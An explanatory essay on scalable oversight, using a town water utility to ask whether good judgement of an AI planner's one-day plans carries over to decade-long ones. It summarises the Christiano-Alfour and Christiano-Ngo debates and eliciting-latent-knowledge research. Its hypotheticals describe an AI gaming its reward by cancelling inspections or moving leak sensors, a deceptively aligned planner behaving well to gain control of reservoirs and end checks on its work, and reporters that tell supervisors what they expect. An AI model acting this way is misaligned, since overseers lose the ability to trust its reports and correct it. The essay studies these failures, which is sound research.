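# From short-horizon to long-horizon evaluation: when approval of an AI's near-term plans carries over to plans years ahead

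## What it means to judge a plan before its consequences arrive

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Much of its practice relies on supervision, in which a person, or an AI system working for a person, judges whether another AI system's proposal is a good idea. Developers use these judgements to test and train AI systems. The judgements are easiest to trust when someone soon finds out whether they were right. Someone who approves a plan for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night, but may have to wait ten years to find out about a ten-year plan, when it is too late to reject it. The question is whether a good record on one-day plans is evidence of good judgement about ten-year plans, and how strong that evidence is. In what follows, the *planner* is the AI system that makes the proposals, and the *supervisor* is whoever judges them,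 whether a person, an AI system, or a person with an AI system's help.

Suppose a town puts a planner in charge of its water. Every morning the planner proposes a schedule for the pumps and valves, and an engineer approves it or sends it back. By evening she can see whether the tanks stayed full, whether the pressure held on the hill, and what the electricity cost. The planner also draws up the maintenance list, and one morning it proposes postponing the inspection of an old water main. That day the tanks stay full, the main stays in service, the crew is free for other jobs, and the figures are slightly better than they would have been with a street dug up. The same is true every day for several years, until the main bursts.

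The fast half of this example is close to existing research. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use language models to forecast water demand two to six hours ahead. A second program then sets pumps and valves, and the team scores the result in simulation on pressure and energy use. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), a proposal for water networks in Jordan, gives an AI agent functions for closing valves and changing pump speeds. An operator must approve critical actions before they run.

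The objectives of such systems can be very short-sighted even when nobody has made a mistake. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a pump scheduler trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in a simulation built from one utility's operating records. Each episode lasted one day, divided into 96 quarter-hour steps. In the version that also accounted for costs, the reward combined whether six tanks stayed within their limits (weight 0.7) with energy cost (weight 0.3). On test cases, that scheduler broke the tank limits 87% less often than the utility's past operation had. The reward did not include the state of the pipes, and a pipe has no time to corrode in a one-day episode. The team did notice another omission from the reward. The scheduler changed its settings so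 often that they feared unforeseen trouble in the system, so they capped it at twelve actions a day. On 40 further test cases, the cap reduced the improvement in violations from 80% to 60%.

The slow half of the example can happen without AI. On 5 June 2024 the Bearspaw South Feedermain, which carries up to about 60% of Calgary's drinking water, ruptured, and restrictions on water use lasted nearly four months. According to the Bearspaw South Feedermain Independent Review Panel's *Final Report* (2026), the utility had known of the risk since 2004, when another main of the same type burst. A 2015 assessment still rated the pipe "low priority", without inspection evidence. The utility earmarked it for inspection in 2017, 2020 and 2022 but did not inspect it. An inspection in 2017 might not have saved the pipe, but the sequence matches the example, with a run of deferrals that were each defensible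 at the time and a failure years later.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for several quantities that differ once one considers the utility. In most research on AI agents, it means *task length*, how long a task takes to carry out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between its start and its completion. It defines an AI system's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that the system can complete at a fixed reliability, such as in half of all attempts. Neither definition covers what happens after the task is done.

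The *consequence horizon* of a plan is how far into the future its important effects reach. Writing "defer" next to an inspection is a single step that takes a minute, but its consequence horizon may be ten years. In Calgary, the rupture came nine years after the "low priority" rating. Conversely, an agent might spend a week planning the pumping schedule for one festival weekend, and all the important effects would be over by Monday. Finishing very long tasks is therefore no evidence of how well a system makes decisions with distant effects. A supervisor who scrutinizes only the big, long tasks may approve, with little thought, the one-minute decision that most needed scrutiny.

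The feedback delay is how long the supervisor waits for information on whether she was right. It can be shorter or longer than the consequence horizon. Good instruments can shorten it, as when a survey of the pipe wall reveals corrosion years before a burst. Bad investigation can lengthen it, because the burst alone doesn't show which decision caused it. In a simulated world the delay can shrink almost to nothing. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes a system for the strategy game Freeciv that branches from saved positions and plays them on to see how they turn out. The current score often disagreed with the eventual outcome, and off-the-shelf language models acting as judges had trouble spotting the positions where it did. The solution was to train a judge on the replays. A town can't do the same with its water main, because it can't go back and replay the years after a decision.

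Distance from the outcome makes judgement harder even when the whole task is short. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tests this for critics, which in some kinds of reinforcement learning estimate how well things will go from a given point. The researchers took agents partway through a task, sampled different possible next actions, continued the task several times from each one, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The critic ordered pairs of actions less accurately the more steps were left, and for the most distant decisions it did little better than guessing. The study measured distance in benchmark steps rather than years, so it provides little direct evidence about plans that take years to play out. It shows, however, that a signal given only at the end can leave the early decisions almost unsupervised.

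### How approval becomes training

Supervisors' approval shapes the system that makes the plans, so a wrong approval can affect more than the plan they approved. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a system's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each output a score that predicts those preferences. Finally, they adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. People don't rate most of the outputs in this last stage. The reward model scores them instead, and it inherits whatever the raters overlooked. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Alignment* that the ratings themselves are less dependable on complex tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and that the reward model may learn them incompletely.

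*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually rate an AI's advice during a conversation or straight after it, before they have acted on the advice or checked it. The study used a browser extension that asked for a second rating after it detected a related later event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, and participants attributed this to having checked the advice rather than to time passing. The evidence is weak, with only eight participants and a borderline statistical result (p = 0.045), and the delays were days at most. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, describes a more general pattern in which training relies on immediate, plentiful signals, such as engagement, when the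 outcomes that matter come late and are hard to observe.

A supervisor can score the pumping plan at seven in the morning, based on her own prediction of how it will go, which is *foresight feedback*. Or she can wait until evening and score it by the meters, which is *hindsight feedback*. The difference is the information she has when she scores it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) makes this point about training models to forecast, arguing that a judge who re-reads what the forecaster already had can only offer another interpretation of it, whereas a later outcome is new evidence.

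The engineer can judge today's pumping with either foresight or hindsight. For the postponed inspection she has, in practice, only foresight, since real hindsight is years off. This evening's meter readings measure only the deferral's effect on a single day, which is nil or slightly positive. If she scored the deferral by them, it would feel like hindsight because the numbers are real.

Foresight feedback need not be hasty, though. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) favour it in *MONA* for future systems more capable than their supervisors. They suggest that a forecast of a plan's value could draw on prediction markets or whole research projects, as long as it does not use the actual outcome of the planner's actions. They exclude the outcome because of *reward hacking*, which they define as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. A planner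 that discovers that cancelling inspections improves the daily figures, and so cancels more of them, is hacking its reward. It can do this without intending harm or knowing that pipes burst. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish a single overrated action, like that cancellation, from hacks that work only as a sequence. For example, the utility's planner might move the leak sensors off the old main in March so that neglecting the main in June does not lower its score. Someone who reviews one step at a time may see nothing alarming in either.

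### What changes between a day and a year

Reward hacking can happen even on the kind of case that the designers trained on. Moving from one-day plans to ten-year plans adds the problem of *distribution shift*, which occurs when the cases a system or a judge meets differ from those on which people trained or tested it. Ji and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still run and jump well, and nothing in its behaviour on the old levels had shown that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Farquhar and colleagues separate this problem from reward hacking because a reward can be wrong even when everything the system learned carries over perfectly. The engineer needs evidence about pipes if her approval was sound for pumping and fails only for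 pipes, but if her approval of deferrals was wrong from the start, more practice on the same ratings will entrench the error.

Distribution shift can affect the supervisor as well as the planner, and many things change at once between a day's plan and a plan for a year or more. One is what the plans contain. A day's plan is a list of pump settings, while a ten-year plan covers budgets, inspections, staff, and which of two mains to duplicate first. A thousand approved pumping schedules may include no choice between repairing a pipe and building a new one. In that case, a supervisor that is itself a trained model has never been corrected on the kind of choice it now has to judge.

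The facts that decide success change too. Today's pumping depends on tank levels, tariffs and demand, nearly all of which the engineer can read off a screen. Whether a main lasts another decade depends on soil, corrosion, traffic, growth in demand and things nobody has listed yet. After a main burst in 2004, Calgary's utility set up a programme to look after its large mains, which concentrated on corrosion from sulphates and gave less attention to chlorides. It assumed that the well-drained gravel around the Bearspaw pipe would not contain much of either. The Bearspaw South Feedermain Independent Review Panel adds that nobody identified the corrosive effect of new road de-icing chemicals. The utility had drawn the right lesson about the 2004 main, but when the Bearspaw pipe failed by the same mechanism, different soil chemistry had driven it.

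The most damaging change may be that the supervisor has fewer chances to learn from mistakes. An engineer who misjudges a pumping plan finds out the same evening, so within a few months she either improves or loses the job. Someone who misjudges a ten-year deferral gets one result in ten years, perhaps after moving to another post. Until then, each year the main holds can be mistaken for evidence that the deferral was right. In Calgary, this pattern persisted through several leadership teams. Slow feedback also makes the first two changes, new kinds of plan and unfamiliar facts, so hard to repair, because a supervisor who got prompt feedback could learn to handle both.

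Skill at judging short plans may still carry over to long ones, but the three changes mean that we can't assume it does. Some of what makes the engineer good at pumping, such as reading the small print and knowing that pressure surges strain weak joints, should also help with pipes.

### Two ways for supervision to fail

Paul Christiano, whose research helped establish training on human feedback, names two main ways this kind of supervision can go wrong. The evaluations may not be good enough, so that plans people would reject on reflection get high ratings. Or training may produce a planner that earns high ratings only as a means to some later goal of its own, and pursues that goal once its circumstances differ from those in training. Researchers call this second failure *deceptive alignment*.

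The postponed inspection at the utility is a failure of evaluation. The planner proposes what scores well and the engineer cannot see the harm in it, so the failure requires no hidden purpose. A deceptively aligned planner would have a different motive, but its conduct would not reveal this for a long time. It might run the pumps flawlessly for three years and inspect every main on schedule so that its clean record persuades the town to give it control of the reservoirs and stop checking its work.

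The main question in moving from short horizons to long ones is whether the supervisor can tell a good long-range plan from a bad one before the results are in. A good record on one-day plans counts in a planner's favour only if an untrustworthy planner would probably have had a worse one. A deceptively aligned planner, which behaves well in order to gain trust, would have the same record. Evaluating its one-day plans more carefully does not help, because those plans are good.

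Better evaluation of long-range plans would help with both problems, up to a point. If the engineer could foresee what a maintenance plan would do to the pipes, she could reject a harmful one without knowing why the planner had proposed it. But this works only for the proposals she sees. Training typically evaluates a sample of a system's decisions, and a planner that runs a town's water supply every day makes many decisions that nobody reviews, for which the town depends on what the planner is trying to do.

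## The day-and-year thought experiment and the reply to it

On 11 December 2022, Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano argued over Slack about whether good judgement of one-day plans would carry over to plans that run for years. Alfour was from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Christiano was then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Conjecture had arranged a series of such discussions, and Miotti (2023), in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, describes the aim as bringing disagreements into the open and identifying the points they depend on. The transcript, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, is quick and informal, and the two ran out of time before settling their main disagreement.

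Alfour was responding to a simple account of supervision that Christiano had just given. Developers take a random sample of a planner's decisions, and people grade them with help from AI assistants. If the grading works well enough, any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably get a low reward. To the planner, ranking actions by reward is then the same as ranking them by how good they are, so training favours a planner that tries to produce good ones. Alfour could not see how this would work for plans too consequential to try out, and asked how anyone could get assistants able to judge such plans without having carried some out, and how anyone would know that the assistants' confidence was justified.

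He proposed a five-step thought experiment to make the difficulty concrete. He said he meant it as a way to understand Christiano's view, not as a refutation.

1. The supervisor, here a group of people working with a supervising AI, is good at evaluating plans up to one day ahead.
2. The planner learns to avoid plans that are bad over a day, or even a week.
3. The planner gains a new capability that lets it plan much further ahead, up to years.
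4. The planner recommends a bad plan with this much longer horizon.
5. The supervisor approves the plan, and people suffer the consequences.

In the water utility example, the engineer's years of good pumping schedules are the first two steps. Then an upgrade lets the planner draft ten-year maintenance programmes, and she approves one that ruins the mains. She still judges pumping schedules as well as she did before. The story therefore shows that someone with an excellent record on short plans can still approve a disastrous long one, but it doesn't show how likely this is.

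### The missing mechanism

When Alfour asked where the thought experiment went wrong, Christiano replied that he didn't think it was "even wrong". He objected that step three, in which the planner learns to plan years ahead, didn't explain how it learned to, though he did not claim that events could never run this way. The planner has carried out no more year-long plans than the supervisor has. So Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan a year ahead without acting on year-long plans, and offered to explain, for any answer Alfour gave, why the supervising AI could learn the same way.

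He could think of dozens of candidate mechanisms himself. The planner might reason deductively, or it might learn to repeat a procedure for a few steps and find that it still works for many. It might also get better at prediction and use its predictions to plan. At the utility, the planner could calculate how long a pipe wall will last from its thickness and corrosion rate, or chain one-day forecasts until they cover a decade. All of these are as useful for checking a plan as for making one. Someone who can project corrosion to choose which main to replace can use the same projection to criticize another person's choice.

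Alfour's own candidate was experience. Developers would train a planner on harder and harder real-world tasks until it had learned enough rules of thumb to start finding new ones by itself, faster than training could supply them. The new rules would depend less on the training objective than on what the planner encountered in its environment, which people are bad at predicting. Christiano thought the crucial step still amounted to "and then a miracle occurs". Some skills that help with short tasks may well help with long ones too, including devising a strategy for an unfamiliar task. But Alfour had not yet explained why the supervising AI would not acquire these skills too, or why the planner would use them against people.

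### One network with two outputs

Christiano's confidence depended on a design in which the planner and the supervising AI are two outputs of a single neural network. One output proposes actions. The other answers people's questions about what those actions would do. For example, if someone asks how turning on a machine would affect the temperature in a room, the answer might give a 30% probability that the temperature falls and 70% that it stays the same.

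Both outputs learn from the same episodes. People reward the planning output based on how they judge the consequences of its plans, with help from the supervising AI. They reward the answering output based on how accurate they judge its answers to be, and they can question the supervising AI further before deciding. Training adjusts the shared part of the network to help with both jobs. If the planner consults a calculator, both outputs receive the result, but the planner gets a low reward if consulting it looked dangerous beforehand. Christiano usually had foresight feedback in mind for the planner's actions, though he didn't think his reply to Alfour depended on it.

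Christiano wanted the supervising AI's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, meaning whatever information about the world the planner already uses when it plans. He did not expect the supervising AI to foresee everything, but he thought training could achieve this narrower aim. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that trains a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The supervising AI could answer questions by reporting the planner's implicit beliefs, and Christiano argued that gradient descent would settle on a different method only if that method had an even lower loss.

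Suppose neither the planner nor the supervising AI has any information about road salt and buried pipes. The planner defers an inspection, the supervising AI sees no problem, and the main bursts. By Christiano's standard, supervision has not failed, because the supervising AI was as well informed as the planner. He told Alfour that he was worried about whether an AI would deliberately use its abilities to disempower people, not whether it would be well calibrated about potentially world-ending plans. A town also needs protection from honest mistakes. Alfour's five steps cover both honest mistakes and deliberate harm, since the long plan in step four only has to be bad, and an ignorant planner can produce a bad plan as easily as a hostile planner can.

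### Alfour's three counters

Alfour first asked how a supervising AI that never tries anything would learn what a planner learns from experience. For example, a planner might search the internet for teaching techniques, try ten, and find that only the last one works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the planner's attempts, because it sees all the same data. This answers the objection only if developers choose the design he described. Christiano noted that a plan by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, differed from his design on this point. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, nothing guarantees that the separate reward model learns what the planner learns.

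Alfour also asked why anyone should expect the supervising AI to be well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Christiano replied that gradient descent would correct systematic overconfidence because doing so would reduce the loss. This argument is convincing when someone eventually learns the right answer. In a regime nobody has tried, the loss can only reflect what people think the right answer is.

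The exchange reflected a wider disagreement about laboratory tests. Alfour expected good behaviour in tests to be weak evidence of how a system would behave once it was acting in the world, storing information in new places and meeting new situations. Christiano thought that researchers could study most of the relevant failures in advance, especially reward hacking, and could look for methods that had no particular reason to break when the stakes became catastrophic. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but long plans give a particular reason for concern because their outcomes arrive too late to correct the judge.

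Alfour cared most about his third counterargument. The two-output design might work well at first, but the planner would write notes, use tools and build other systems, until the thing doing the predicting and acting was much larger than the original network. The network's implicit beliefs would then matter less and less, and the planner might not even notice the change. Christiano himself offered the simplest version, in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job.

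He replied that this moves the problem to the successor. If aligning the planner is hard only because it will build a successor that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why aligning the successor is hard. If the answer is always that it will build another successor, the difficulty is never explained. He also pointed out that people would judge the planner's decisions partly by their effect on alignment, so they should give a low rating to a plan to build a dangerous successor.

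Alfour answered that as the system grew, people would see less and less of the relevant computation and its consequences, so their ratings would not reflect those effects. He compared this to the way human cultures, after language and writing, came to pursue things further and further from what evolution had selected for. Christiano thought that people who worried about writing before it was invented could reasonably have left the problem to their descendants, who would have a long time to deal with it. He expected AI systems to change faster, but also to get better at handling the change. Alfour accepted that he needed to show why the problem would grow faster than the ability to handle it, but time ran out before he could try.

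In this part of *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Christiano limits his own reply by conceding that a network working with an outside workspace, even pencil and paper, can carry out kinds of reasoning that the network alone does not. Such a combination could in principle disempower everyone even if nothing in the network represented that fact. At the utility, the planner might write a rule for ranking repairs, a spreadsheet might apply it, and a contractor's software might drop whatever comes last. Old mains would go uninspected, although no part of the arrangement contained that information. A supervising AI could faithfully report everything in the planner's network without revealing the problem. The buck-passing reply does not answer this case, because there is no successor to align.

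### Knowledge that the supervisor does not report

The symmetry between planner and supervisor is strongest when both jobs need the same knowledge of the world. Writing a ten-year maintenance plan that reliably keeps the water running requires a good model of how pipes age, and so does reviewing it well. This is also true of some of the most frightening cases. A planner that sets out to take control of a town's reservoirs over five years must predict a good deal about how people will react, and in Christiano's design the network that makes these predictions also answers the supervisor's questions. But a planner needs no such foresight to cause harm by neglecting a pipe until it bursts.

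Even when the network contains the knowledge, the supervising AI may not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem a year before the discussion with Alfour. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

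To forecast this footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap into account, so in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training it to tell people so. A natural first attempt, which Christiano later described to Alfour, is to add a second output and train it on questions that people can answer confidently. Christiano and colleagues call this output the reporter. Developers hope that it will keep answering honestly when people can no longer tell what has happened.

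Two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as people answer the training questions correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. After a swap that fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel some of the training examples, the human simulator has the lower training loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

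This undercuts Christiano's argument that gradient descent would abandon honest reporting only for something with a lower loss. The human simulator's loss equals the honest reporter's when people's labels are perfect, and is lower when they are not. Christiano acknowledged the difficulty to Alfour, telling him that his own work concentrated on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervising AI does not use that understanding. So his reply to the thought experiment relies on solving a problem that he regarded as unsolved.

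Breaking the tie is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the idea that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness and describing an arbitrary world that fits the footage. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is too.

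Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the difficulty into theorems. Let *Y* be the fact that someone asks about and *e* the evidence available to the system. They call an answer *y* honest if the system's own model of the world makes it at least as probable as any alternative *y′*:

P(*Y* = *y* | *e*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | *e*)

Their evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. A system that has learned to give the evaluator's best guess instead of its own is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalization of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally under that reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce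 an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some equally capable systems over others.

One of the two theorems applies however developers train an AI to supervise ten-year maintenance plans. If they include ten-year questions in its training, people will grade some answers wrongly, probably in a regular way, such as by giving too much weight to a clean daily record. If they leave such questions out, the grading may be perfect, but the training doesn't determine how the supervising AI will answer them.

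The theorems are weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. With perfect grading, the result is only that training *may* go wrong, and Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. The result also does not cover methods that examine the network's internals or have a built-in bias towards honest answers. Real networks are also not optimal in all conditions and do not copy every regularity in their graders' mistakes. But the proof assumes away a serious difficulty by giving the people and the system the same list of variables. A planner might represent pipes in terms that match nothing in an engineer's vocabulary, which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

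Small experiments give some support to both sides. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can read signs of truth or falsehood from a model's internal activity even when its text is misleading. The researchers then tried to get a model to answer as if for a better evaluator than any in its training. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and the rewards often favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt included a label stating how easily swayed the evaluator was. At the end, the researchers switched to a label for an evaluator stricter than any in training.

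Averaged over nine training runs, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Six of the runs learned to follow the label well and three did not, although they differed only in random seed. The result suggests that training with flawed feedback can sometimes bring out better answers than the feedback rewarded. But a supervisor of ten-year plans would need far more reliability, and the task here, adding two single digits, required no foresight.

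### Judging a decade without its outcome

For a one-day plan, the outcome can help distinguish between the two reporters. If the supervising AI predicts in the morning that the tanks will stay full, the meters show by evening whether it was right. An answer that just repeats the engineer's expectation will score worse whenever she was wrong and the network's own prediction was right. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that labels based on what really happened, in cases that would have fooled human observers, would favour the direct translator. For a ten-year plan, no such labels arrive during training, so an error that the engineer and the supervising AI share can go uncorrected.

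They consider making such labels by hand. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then records what really happened. At the utility, an engineer could similarly plant a hidden fault in a simulated network and check whether the supervising AI reports it. This method catches a reporter that copies what an ordinary observer would conclude. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible using only human concepts would find every fault a human could think of planting and still miss one that depended on chemistry nobody had considered.

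People could use AI help to learn that chemistry first. But learning to explain something may take much more computation than learning to predict it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A version that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. Similarly, a planner could need less computation to learn which mains to replace than a supervising AI would need to learn to explain the choice to an engineer, even with identical data. Christiano and colleagues argue that this gap could remain even if the leading proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between AI systems, worked as hoped.

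In an appendix they sketch a way to avoid asking anyone to judge a distant future directly. A person judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours, and chooses the future version of herself, or the other person, she would most like to make later judgements. That person chooses the next in the same way, and so on down a long chain. The AI predicts all these choices in advance, then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

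For the water main, the chain might end with an engineer ten years from now who has the record of the burst. If the AI predicts that she will regret the deferral, it should propose the inspection today, even though today's engineer sees nothing wrong with waiting. So a person who can judge only a day ahead may still be able to guide decisions that play out over a decade.

The scheme depends on three strong assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assume that eliciting latent knowledge is already solved, that the AI can predict reasonably well what future people would say, and that keeping people safe in the meantime is relatively easy. They acknowledge that small errors at each handover could send the chain off course, though they think people already run the same risk whenever they make choices that shape who they become. The utility example shows a further weakness. The engineer at the end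 of the chain exists only in the AI's forecast, so if the forecast leaves out road salt, she will see a sound pipe and have no complaint. The AI therefore can't learn from her imagined approval what it would learn from a real burst.

### One plan that passes

Even if the planner and the supervisor have equal knowledge, the planner needs only one plan that gets a high rating, while the supervisor has to avoid overrating any plan the planner might propose. Training rewards high ratings, so it also favours plans that the supervisor overrates. The harm depends on how many plans the planner compares and how the supervisor's errors are spread among them.

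Christiano's design gives some protection. If the planner's network predicts that people will approve a plan because they will overlook the corrosion, the supervising AI has access to that prediction and can warn them if it reports what it has. But a planner that cancels inspections only because the daily figures improve has made no such prediction, so its network may contain no warning for the supervising AI to report.

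The supervisor also has an advantage in that she can reject a plan for a single serious flaw, or simply because she doesn't understand it. Refusing is a good policy when the proposal is to hand over control of the reservoirs. It works less well for maintenance, because a town that rejects every ten-year plan still has to manage its pipes somehow during those years. Even leaving them alone is an unreviewed plan with a long consequence horizon.

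### What remains unproved

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Christiano asked for a reason to expect supervision to fail, and if Alfour could not give a mechanism, his argument for pessimism was incomplete. But a town deciding whether to let a planner run its mains for ten years needs a reason to expect supervision to work, and the lack of a known mechanism for failure is not enough.

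To provide it, Christiano's side would have to show that a supervising AI reports what the network knows on questions whose answers nobody can check. It would also have to show that the relevant knowledge is in the network, rather than spread across its notes and tools, and that the ratings stay reliable when a planner searches for plans that score well. The discussion with Alfour established none of this, and Christiano did not claim it had.

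Alfour's argument also has gaps. He did not identify a way for the planner to learn long-range planning that a supervising AI with the same data could not also use, and he did not get to the argument that merged systems would change faster than anyone could learn to manage them. Step four, where the planner recommends the bad plan, also needs an explanation. Ignorance or a flawed reward would be enough to explain the neglected water main. But if the planner deliberately works against people, Alfour would have to explain why training on short tasks gave it that aim. Christiano had already debated a similar question with another researcher, Richard Ngo.

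## Which motive an AI carries from short tasks to long ones

In early 2021, Christiano and Ngo argued in the comments under an essay in which Ngo criticized one of Christiano's scenarios. In that scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, until they steer society more than people's intentions do. A police force run this way might reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Ngo doubted that training on easily measured targets would produce systems that pursued them over months and years. He asked how anyone would train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later.

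Alfour's five steps are about whether a supervisor would recognize a bad long-range plan, while Ngo and Christiano were discussing why a planner would propose one. Training that rewards near-term approval leaves the planner with some motive that earns approval on short tasks. Many motives could earn the same approval, and what the planner does with a ten-year task depends on which one it has.

### A ten-minute goal and a ten-year goal

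Ngo mainly argued that lengthening a task usually turns it into a different task. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. Adding to someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research.

Suppose the town trains the water utility's planner to reduce complaints. In ten minutes the planner can do little except answer the phone politely, and in a day it can send a crew to a leak. Over ten years it could replace the worst mains, or it could make complaining so tedious that people give up. Training on ten-minute tasks gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Ngo called such goals underspecified, meaning that the training examples don't settle what the goal requires on a long task. He made a partial exception for prediction, because "predict accurately"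 is a natural idea that means much the same thing over a minute and over a year.

Ngo therefore expected a more general motive to carry over. Developers train systems to follow a huge variety of instructions, and the text on which language models first train is full of people asking for things and getting them. Ngo thought this might be enough data for a system to learn the motive "follow instructions", though not "reduce reports of crime". A system with the general motive would approach a ten-year task by trying to do what people had asked, without particularly favoring whatever is easy to measure. He thought the same training could also supply enough examples to encourage a system to seek influence, so he didn't offer this as a general case against worrying about AI.

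Christiano agreed that very short and very long tasks differ, but argued that developers will keep training on longer tasks until the tasks are useful. Maximizing someone's wealth over 100 minutes is almost useless, except in something like day trading, where the market prices every position immediately. Tasks long enough to be useful will involve preparing for the future and gaining money or other flexible influence, as will still longer tasks. At the utility, a one-year budget does resemble a ten-year programme more than a day's pumping, because it includes trade-offs between repairs and reserves, and between this summer's crews and next summer's. But a year is too short for much corrosion to show, so the planner could learn the strategy of long plans from the budget without learning the facts those plans depend on.

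He also listed ways in which a system trained on 100-day tasks might come to handle 10,000-day ones. Besides the deduction and repeated forecasting that he later suggested to Alfour, the system might gain flexible influence today and then, tomorrow, follow a plan that is one day shorter. Or it might have learned to group hours into days and days into weeks, and use the same procedure to group months into years. Some ways of reasoning would fail on longer tasks, but training on gradually longer tasks would remove them. Christiano expected many of the surviving methods to preserve something close to the goal the system had pursued on short tasks, which would make matters worse if that goal was an easily measured one.

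Ngo replied that a good goal is also closely related to the goal the system pursues on short tasks. That short-term goal has an "obedience" aspect and a "produces high scores" aspect, and the question is which of them the system extends to long tasks.

### Doing what people ask or what they would rate highly

Ngo at first thought Christiano was predicting narrow motives, such as a system trained to reduce crime learning to reduce reported crime instead. During the discussion, he realized that Christiano mainly meant a broader motive, to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Ngo found this more plausible because a system could learn it from almost any kind of training.

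The training Ngo described could produce either motive. Developers take a large language model such as GPT-3, give it an instruction in ordinary language, and reward it if a person thinks it has done the task successfully. When the person can check the task, doing it successfully and being thought to have done so are the same thing. If the engineer at the utility asks for full tanks by evening, an instruction-following planner fills them, and so does a rating-seeking planner, because the engineer will look at the meters.

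Their plans can differ when she asks for a network that will last thirty years. The instruction-follower looks for the mains most likely to fail, while the rating-seeker looks for the plan she will like best, which may concentrate on the pipes she already worries about. If she judges plans well, the two plans may still be the same.

Christiano gave two reasons for taking rating-seeking seriously. First, the fact that long tasks are different does not favour either motive, because both have to generalise equally far beyond the training examples. Second, rating-seeking probably fits the training data better, as the human simulator does when people mislabel examples. He also thought that "what would this person rate highly if asked?" was, in an informal sense, a better-specified target than even following the spirit of an instruction.

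Ngo's answer depended on what the system can observe. During training it receives instructions, discusses them with people, and acts on what they tell it. The reward changes the system afterwards, but the system may not observe it. Ngo argued that a system is more likely to form goals about people's intentions, which it deals with directly, than about a quantity it never sees. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness without giving them the concept of fitness. He conceded that when a system can fool people, it gets more reward for looking obedient than for being obedient. But it would not be good at fooling them for most of training, so he hoped that its core motives would form before deception was rewarded.

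Christiano drew a different lesson from evolution. People have many desires that resemble fitness, such as wanting children even in unfamiliar circumstances and caring about their legacy in the distant future, as well as many that look like accidents. He also thought that models were already responding to quirks in the labelling process and forming simple representations of how people oversee them, which Ngo had expected to happen late.

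Ngo's argument therefore requires the system to become obedient before it has a usable idea of its raters. This looks doubtful for a planner built on a language model, which learns from text about bosses, examiners and customer ratings before anyone rewards it for anything. But a model can have the concept without being motivated by it, so Ngo's argument about motives could still hold if the early rewards mostly reinforced doing what people said. Neither Ngo nor Christiano had experimental evidence on this. Ngo observed that the whole discussion relied on a notion of "natural generalization" that nobody had properly worked out, and Christiano agreed.

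### Measurements too expensive to train on

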